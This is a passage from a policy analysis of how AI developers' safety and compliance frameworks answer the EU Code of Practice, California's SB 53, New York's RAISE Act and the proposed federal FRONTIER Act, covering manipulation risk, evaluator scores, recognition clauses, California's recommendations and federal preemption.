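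In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| Developer | Document and date | Stated purpose | Main risks | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" | CBRN, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control | Not in the December announcement; listed by 23 July 2026 |
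| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Voluntary policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Not among its thresholds |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the Code | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | Listed, but with no risk tiers |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Voluntary policy | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Not among its categories |
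| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | Company safety policy | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated research, misalignment | Listed |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 8 April 2026 | Company safety policy | Chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control | Not listed |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, 30 December 2025 | SB 53 | Malicious use, loss of control | Not listed |
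| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, 30 June 2026 | Follows the Code; SB 53 not named | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control | Listed, but with no section of its own |

### Does manipulation appear only in European material?

Manipulation is a good test of the Code's influence, because the Code requires signatories to assess it and the state laws don't list it. Among the documents that developers also use to comply with California's law, only those from companies that signed the Code's safety chapter list manipulation. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed the chapter and now list it, while Meta refused to sign and doesn't list it.

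The dates also suggest that developers listed manipulation because of the Code. The Commission gained its power to fine developers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI listed manipulation that May and xAI in June, and by 23 July Anthropic had added it to the public description of its compliance framework. Anthropic's case is less certain because its December announcement was about California and may have left out a risk the framework already covered. Google listed manipulation eight months before OpenAI, so it may have had its own reasons.

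OpenAI's and xAI's documents are less complete on manipulation than on the other three risks in the Code. OpenAI writes that it is "still in the early stages" of learning to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on what thousands of users do. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, and OpenAI defines them for only three. xAI explains how it addresses each of the other three risks, but not manipulation.

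OpenAI's document is also its California framework, so the state's Attorney General might try to enforce a promise about manipulation that SB 53 does not require. OpenAI could respond that the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so the law does not cover anything else in the document. This may never matter, because OpenAI promises so little on manipulation that the promise would be hard to break.

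### Where did the wording come from?

OpenAI's document draws on both the EU Code and California's law. Its definitions of cyber and CBRN risk closely match those in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR based mainly on the Code. For instance, both refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". OpenAI added California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and placed autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control.

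OpenAI refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the state laws also count serious injuries. This difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that its systemic risks include every catastrophic risk under SB 53.

METR had assembled its example in much the same way. The November 2025 version has a key showing which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. It also has a section on reports about internal use, which METR added after the August version, when it began to take account of California's law.

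xAI's June framework seems to borrow from OpenAI's. Both companies promise to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category and incorporate appropriate safety margins", and the sentence before that is also the same in both documents. But xAI's framework doesn't define any risk tiers. Like the wrong section number in New York's bill, this looks like a leftover from someone else's text. It's also possible that both companies worked from a common draft, or that xAI defines its tiers in a document it hasn't published.

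If developers copy each other's compliance documents, the documents will become more alike even where the laws differ. Developers and regulators now also borrow from each other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks also served as a foundation for regulation.

### How do outside studies rate the frameworks?

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risk, and came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the AI laws.

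Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where such a company would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The companies did worst on several things the Code requires. Most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their plans for loss of control mostly described research they hoped to do. These results support CSET's view that the Code went far beyond industry practice in 2025.

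The Oxford study that CSIS cites found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the Code, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both can be right, because a company that writes that it "may consider" pausing development has addressed a subject in the Code, but nobody can predict from that sentence when it would pause. Stelling and colleagues found that companies use phrases like this for many of the most important decisions.

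The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) was similarly critical. Using evidence up to 8 November 2025, it concluded that even the strongest companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight.

These scores predate nearly all of the compliance documents, so they serve only as a baseline for them. They also measure what companies published, so a company with careful private procedures and a short public policy would score badly. At least one weakness has since shrunk on paper. xAI's June framework describes a process for finding risks beyond its four main categories, in steps that follow the Code.

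### The least demanding text or the most demanding?

A developer writing one document for several regimes could adopt the strictest rule on each subject or promise only the minimum that might be acceptable everywhere. OpenAI and xAI have done some of both.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Same | Same |
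| Risk tiers | Measurable tiers for all four risks | Tiers for three risks; those for loss of control are mostly "exploratory" | Mentions tiers but defines none |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | "May" seek their input | No section on them |
| Attackers that security should stop | A skilled non-state group and insiders, at least | Insiders; no outside group defined | Non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored attackers |
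| The company's own use of a model | Only if the risks are acceptable | Covered "in some cases" | Only if the risks are acceptable |

The commitment in the first row is a real gain for California. Neither state enacted a ban on releasing dangerous models, but OpenAI has promised in its California framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. If it broke that promise, California's Attorney General could sue. The promise is weaker than a statutory ban because OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but the company would struggle to defend a release that its own safety staff had judged unacceptable.

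The row on evaluators is less encouraging. "May" is enough for California but not for the Code.

xAI's documents also show how a company can cover more risks while promising less that outsiders can check. Its December framework contained two numerical limits. A model could answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was remarkably lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Still, anyone with the test could have checked it. The June framework has neither number. It covers four risks instead of two, and promises that xAI will judge whether each is acceptable.

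OpenAI designed its framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and both OpenAI and Anthropic keep their more ambitious ideas in voluntary policies. Anthropic says its voluntary policy reflects best practice "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Companies have a good legal reason to write their frameworks this way, since SB 53 penalises companies that break their commitments.

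The separation lets companies try out new methods in a voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit each time one fails. But it also makes that policy easier to weaken, because SB 53's duty to justify changes applies to the compliance framework. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's February revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep.

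Meta has not signed the Code, but it has promised to publish a report on each advanced model explaining why it decided to deploy the model and where its testing fell short. Signatories must tell the AI Office why they accept a model's remaining risk, but the Code does not require them to tell the public.

OpenAI and xAI may do more than these documents suggest, because the AI Office receives their full frameworks and Model Reports, which are mostly confidential. OpenAI's full framework might require outside testing of every major model and define tiers for manipulation. OpenAI would then be following the stricter rule in practice, even though its public text says only "may". But the public text does show that OpenAI has not made that promise in a document that California can enforce.

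Better wording wouldn't settle whether the models are safe, either. Seth and Sankarapu distinguish between satisfying the letter of a law, which a developer can do with its own paperwork, and making claims that outsiders can verify. They rate SB 53 worse than Article 55 on verifiability. In their view, outsiders could check some of the claims made under Article 55 if developers gave them structured access, but checking those made under SB 53 requires a kind of access that no independent verifier has at scale.

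### Are the documents detailed enough for New York?

Neither OpenAI's framework nor xAI's mentions New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI's refers to "various frontier AI laws, including" California's and the EU's, so the company may intend it to cover New York's too. But parts of OpenAI's text look too general for a law that requires a description "in detail".

OpenAI promises to report incidents to the authorities "within the required deadlines", but it doesn't specify who decides whether an event is reportable or how quickly that person must act, which matters when the deadline is 72 hours. For model weights, OpenAI mentions encryption, logging and approval by more than one person. That is more than Cedar's first clause offered, but it doesn't identify who approves access or how often anyone reviews that access.

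OpenAI could fix this by adding a few pages before 1 January. If it added them to the shared document, California could enforce the new details too, so New York's two extra words would raise the standard in both states. OpenAI could avoid that by writing a separate framework for New York, but it would then have to explain to customers and officials in California why theirs is vaguer.

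## Does compliance in one place count in another, and will the texts stay aligned?

A developer that follows the Code gets no legal credit for it in California or New York, and its filings in either state do not replace any of its EU duties. Its staff can reuse much of their work, but they have to file it separately in each jurisdiction.

The wording that California and New York share may not last either. Newsom's advisers want California to require much more than SB 53 does, DIGIT can interpret the same words differently in New York, and Congress is considering a bill that could replace most of both laws.

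### What can replace a filing?

SB 53 has one recognition clause, which covers federal rules on incident reporting. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are roughly equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that tells Cal OES it will follow the designated federal rule complies with California's incident-reporting section as long as it follows that rule. Breaking the federal rule then also violates SB 53. The federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California.

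New York has a similar clause, but developers must still send DIGIT copies of their reports. Illinois's clause applies only if the federal law also requires independent audits. These clauses are of little use for now because Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier developers. Even with such a law, California and New York would still require the safety framework, the transparency report and the summaries of internal-use risk.

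Developers can show that they meet Article 55 of the AI Act by following the Code, complying with a harmonised European standard once one exists, or demonstrating "alternative adequate means". Meta could choose the third option and submit documents it wrote for California. But the Commission would still judge whether they showed compliance with Article 55, even if California had approved them. If Meta had never assessed its model for harmful manipulation, for example, its California documents would not make up for that omission.

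None of these texts provides for compliance on one side of the Atlantic to count on the other. A developer can use a California document as evidence in the EU and cite the Code in its California framework, but neither regulator has to accept the other's conclusion.

### OpenAI's proposal for Code signatories

OpenAI asked California for much broader recognition in August 2025, while SB 53 was still in the legislature. It proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency that tests models. OpenAI had already signed the Code, so it would have benefited from the proposal.

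The proposal had some merit. The Code is stricter than SB 53 on most subjects, including outside testing, model security and the decision to release a model. If a developer follows the Code carefully, preparing a second set of documents for California may add little safety. Recognition would also have given Meta a reason to sign the Code, which it had just refused to do.

But the Commission doesn't treat signing the Code as proof of compliance, and in August 2025 it was still a year away from being able to fine anyone under these rules. California would have exempted companies from its own law because of a promise that nobody could yet enforce with a fine.

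OpenAI's proposal would also have left the public with less information. Most of what signatories write under the Code is confidential, while SB 53 relies on publication. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its system cards. Under the proposal, OpenAI might not have needed a California framework.

The option of a federal agreement was weaker still, because an agreement to let government scientists test a model doesn't necessarily require the developer to publish anything, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. If the agreement is voluntary, the developer may also be able to end it.

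California could have accepted individual documents instead. For example, it could have let a signatory send Cal OES a copy of its EU incident report if the report also explained why the event met California's definition. That would have saved some work, and the state would still have learned of the incident.

The legislature did not adopt OpenAI's proposal. SB 53 gives Code signatories no special treatment, and its clause on federal incident rules is much narrower than OpenAI wanted. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet lobbied against the bill and said they preferred uniform federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Anthropic supported it, though its policy chief, Jack Clark, called federal standards "essential". By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law.

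### Who can change the rules?

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year, based on public input, technological developments and international standards (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The recommendations concern who and what the law covers, so the department could propose a different compute or revenue threshold, but only the legislature can enact it.

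If California lowered its threshold from 10^26 to 3x10^25 FLOP, Alder would have duties there but still none in New York. California's threshold would be closer to the EU's and further from that of New York, which copied California's law.

New York can change its rules with less publicity. DIGIT can issue regulations on how to apply the statute's definitions, though it can't rewrite them. It could decide how much detail a framework needs, or what facts give a developer a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A lawyer who compared only the two states' statutes would miss these differences. DIGIT could also use this power to bring New York's rules closer to California's, for example by accepting California's reporting form.

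Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage revision of the Code as appropriate, particularly as new standards emerge. A stricter Code would affect signatories without changing Article 55 or California's law. OpenAI uses one public framework for both the EU and California, so it would have to decide whether to make the new promises enforceable in California too.

A harmonised European standard would be a bigger change, because developers could no longer rely on the Code for the duties the standard covered. It could make the rules diverge further if European bodies wrote it without considering American law. But if they based it on an international standard, developers could also cite that standard in their state frameworks.

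Both sides of the American debate have shown some interest in shared testing standards. California's advisers want state safety standards to refer to national and international ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, has suggested using the International Organization for Standardization's work in AI audits, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). A shared standard for testing would probably save developers more work than shared statutory wording has, though they would still have to file the results separately.

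### California's November recommendations

Newsom's September order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes, according to KPBS' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). He published the result two days later. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University.

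The table draws on Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| Subject | SB 53 today | Recommendation | Nearest existing rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer sets its own | The state sets a minimum | The Code |
| Outside checks | Optional | Independent testing during training, development and deployment | The Code's external evaluators |
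| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours | New York's 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Mainly employees who manage risk | Add contractors and former employees | The EU's Whistleblowing Directive |
| Shutdown | No power under SB 53 | Developers must be able to shut models down; the state can order it in an emergency | The Commission's power to request a withdrawal |
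| AI that designs AI | No separate limit | The state can cap it and require developers to disclose the computing power they use for it | None |

The first row would change SB 53 the most. No California agency currently has to judge whether Cedar's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is too high. A state standard could set that threshold, or at least the method for choosing it. California would then regulate the content of a framework, as the Code does, and a lawyer could no longer protect Cedar by making its promises vague.

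The 48-hour deadline would make California's report due before New York's. In the earlier example of the deleted log entries, Cedar would have to tell New York by 11:00 on Sunday 9 May 2027. If California's 48 hours ran from the same moment as New York's 72, Cedar would have to tell Cal OES by 11:00 on Saturday 8 May, instead of by 21 May.

There is disagreement about whether SB 53 already protects contractors who act as whistleblowers. The state's advisers propose adding contractors, so they evidently don't think the law clearly protects them now.

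The advisers also tried to address the problem of companies choosing their own auditors. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or expertise. Officials might also assign auditors to companies. Those auditors would have less reason to please Cedar, since Cedar could not decide whether to rehire them.

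In September, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws provide some of the mechanisms for carrying out the November recommendations, but neither makes them binding. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, but Newsom is unlikely to sign them because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will replace him in January.

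Some of New York's plans to go further are in the RAISE Act itself, which lets DIGIT consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The separate bill on annual outside verification would go beyond what DIGIT clearly has the power to do by regulation. If both states added outside checks, New York's verifier might read company records while California's tested the model. Cedar could then need two sets of outside verifiers, even though the two laws started from the same text.

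### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, after splitting up their Great American AI Act draft. The House sent the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

Much of the bill comes from the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as posted on Trahan's website, uses California's exact wording when it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It also uses California's phrase "theft by false pretense" and thresholds of 10^26 operations, 50 people and $1 billion.

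Several edits would fix problems in the state laws:

- Theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Cedar would have to report the harmless theft of its weights, and OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.
- Catastrophic risk would include help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available. That could cover the earlier hospital attack, in which a gang member approved each step, if the death toll passed 50.
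- A developer would count as large if it had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Birch, with $100 million in annual revenue, would qualify if it had spent that much.

The bill would also require all large developers to be audited yearly. Very large ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. A developer that broke a rule for 30 days could owe $30 million for one violation, far more than SB 53 clearly allows.

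The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison. These powers go well beyond any in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

In return, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The word "new" makes the bar unclear, because California could argue that its duties, which date from 2025, are not new. But section 9 would also bar states from enforcing such laws, and according to Trahan's summary it is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*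 (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office said the bill would federalise those laws. A court would probably give some weight to that purpose, but Congress could avoid the dispute by rewriting the sentence.

The bill's sponsors no longer agree on its terms. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI that helps build new AI.

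### What would each version do to the state laws?

The table assumes that courts would apply the July bar to existing state laws, as its sponsors intended. The last column assumes that Trahan's new version keeps the July definitions, which nobody can confirm until she releases the text.

| State rule | July bill: federal bar | November proposal: federal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Shared framework duty | A federal duty in similar words replaces it | Survives where it is more protective |
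| New York's "in detail" | Blocked | Probably survives |
| Shared definition of a critical safety incident | A broader federal definition replaces it | At risk, because the federal definition covers more |
| Illinois's audit | A federal audit replaces it | Survives where it is stricter |
| California's whistleblower protections | Probably survive, since they are outside the three areas | Probably survive |
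| California's current suit against OpenAI | Probably survives, since it relies on general laws | Probably survives |

The federal bar would end most differences between California and New York by taking away the states' power to set different rules. Most of the wording they share would become federal law, and a federal official would fill in the details. DIGIT would lose most of its work on frameworks and incidents. California could not enact most of its November recommendations on audits and reporting.

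A state might still be able to order a model shut down, because Section 9 lists transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not shutdowns. A developer could argue that a state order would conflict with the federal emergency power, but the bill's clause making that power exclusive applies only to federal officials.

A federal minimum would leave California and New York free to add different rules. But it could displace some of their shared text, because parts of that text are weaker than the July bill. For example, both states require companies to report a theft of weights only if someone is hurt. If the federal rule required a report without any injury, Cedar would have to report such a theft despite the narrower state definition.

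Much would depend on whether a court compared individual rules or whole laws. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were five days, California's fifteen-day deadline would be less protective and New York's three-day one more protective. But if the court compared whole laws, New York's weak whistleblower protection might count against its short deadline. Comparing individual rules would be easier and would better fit the idea of a minimum standard.

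A federal minimum could also make the states' recognition clauses useful for the first time. If the federal incident rules were at least roughly equivalent to California's, Cal OES could designate them, and Cedar could then satisfy California's rules by reporting to the Department of Commerce. New York could do the same but would still require a copy of the report. The July bill requires independent audits, so it would also meet Illinois's extra condition. Cedar could end up with one main incident report for the whole country even if Congress left the state laws in place, though it would still have to report separately to the AI Office.

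### One national rulebook or several state ones?

The industry mainly argues that companies need one set of rules they can follow everywhere. Schruers told the panel, which Keith covered, that inconsistent laws are especially costly for smaller businesses and may lead some to leave a state. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the June draft, warning that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would help China.

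CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from taxes on the growth that faster AI adoption would bring. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

These arguments are stronger against state AI laws in general than against the frontier laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and very few concerned models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small business that uses a chatbot has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The companies with duties are mostly rich, and the state texts are already so similar that the extra cost comes mainly from repeated filing. But that cost will rise if California adopts its recommendations and other states choose different ones.

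State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". His bill used California's 10^26-operation and $500 million thresholds, along with its 15-day deadline, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate after the White House opposed it, and he plans to bring it back.

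Fiefia told the same panel that the three-year federal bar in the June draft would be too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, whose Section 9 has no end date. But he also said that Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the subject of the frontier laws. His position therefore supports passing a good federal law as much as keeping the state ones.

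Critics of a federal bar worry that Congress would pass a weak law and then fail to update it. In the MeriTalk report, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls state lawmakers a "backstop" when Congress stalls. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the draft's three-year freeze in court to strike down state laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Keith's panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, he argued, courts could resolve any direct conflicts under ordinary rules, without a special bar.

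Butler's approach is the best of these for frontier models. California found the gap in its incident definition only when the definition failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the July bill fixed that gap nine days after the attack ended. If federal law barred state rules, a similar mistake in the federal law would remain everywhere until Congress or a federal regulator fixed it, whereas a federal minimum would let one state fix it first. A few very large companies would have more paperwork, which recognition of federal reports could reduce.

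### Will Congress act?

The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce her version. Democrats will then control both chambers, and several of them favour treating federal standards as a minimum. Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership, would reject a bill that treated them as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will also be in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

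But President Trump can veto what Congress passes, and in March his administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them.

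Neither Butler nor Fiefia expects a comprehensive federal law within a year. California's legislature could act sooner, and DIGIT could issue its first rules without waiting for Congress or California.
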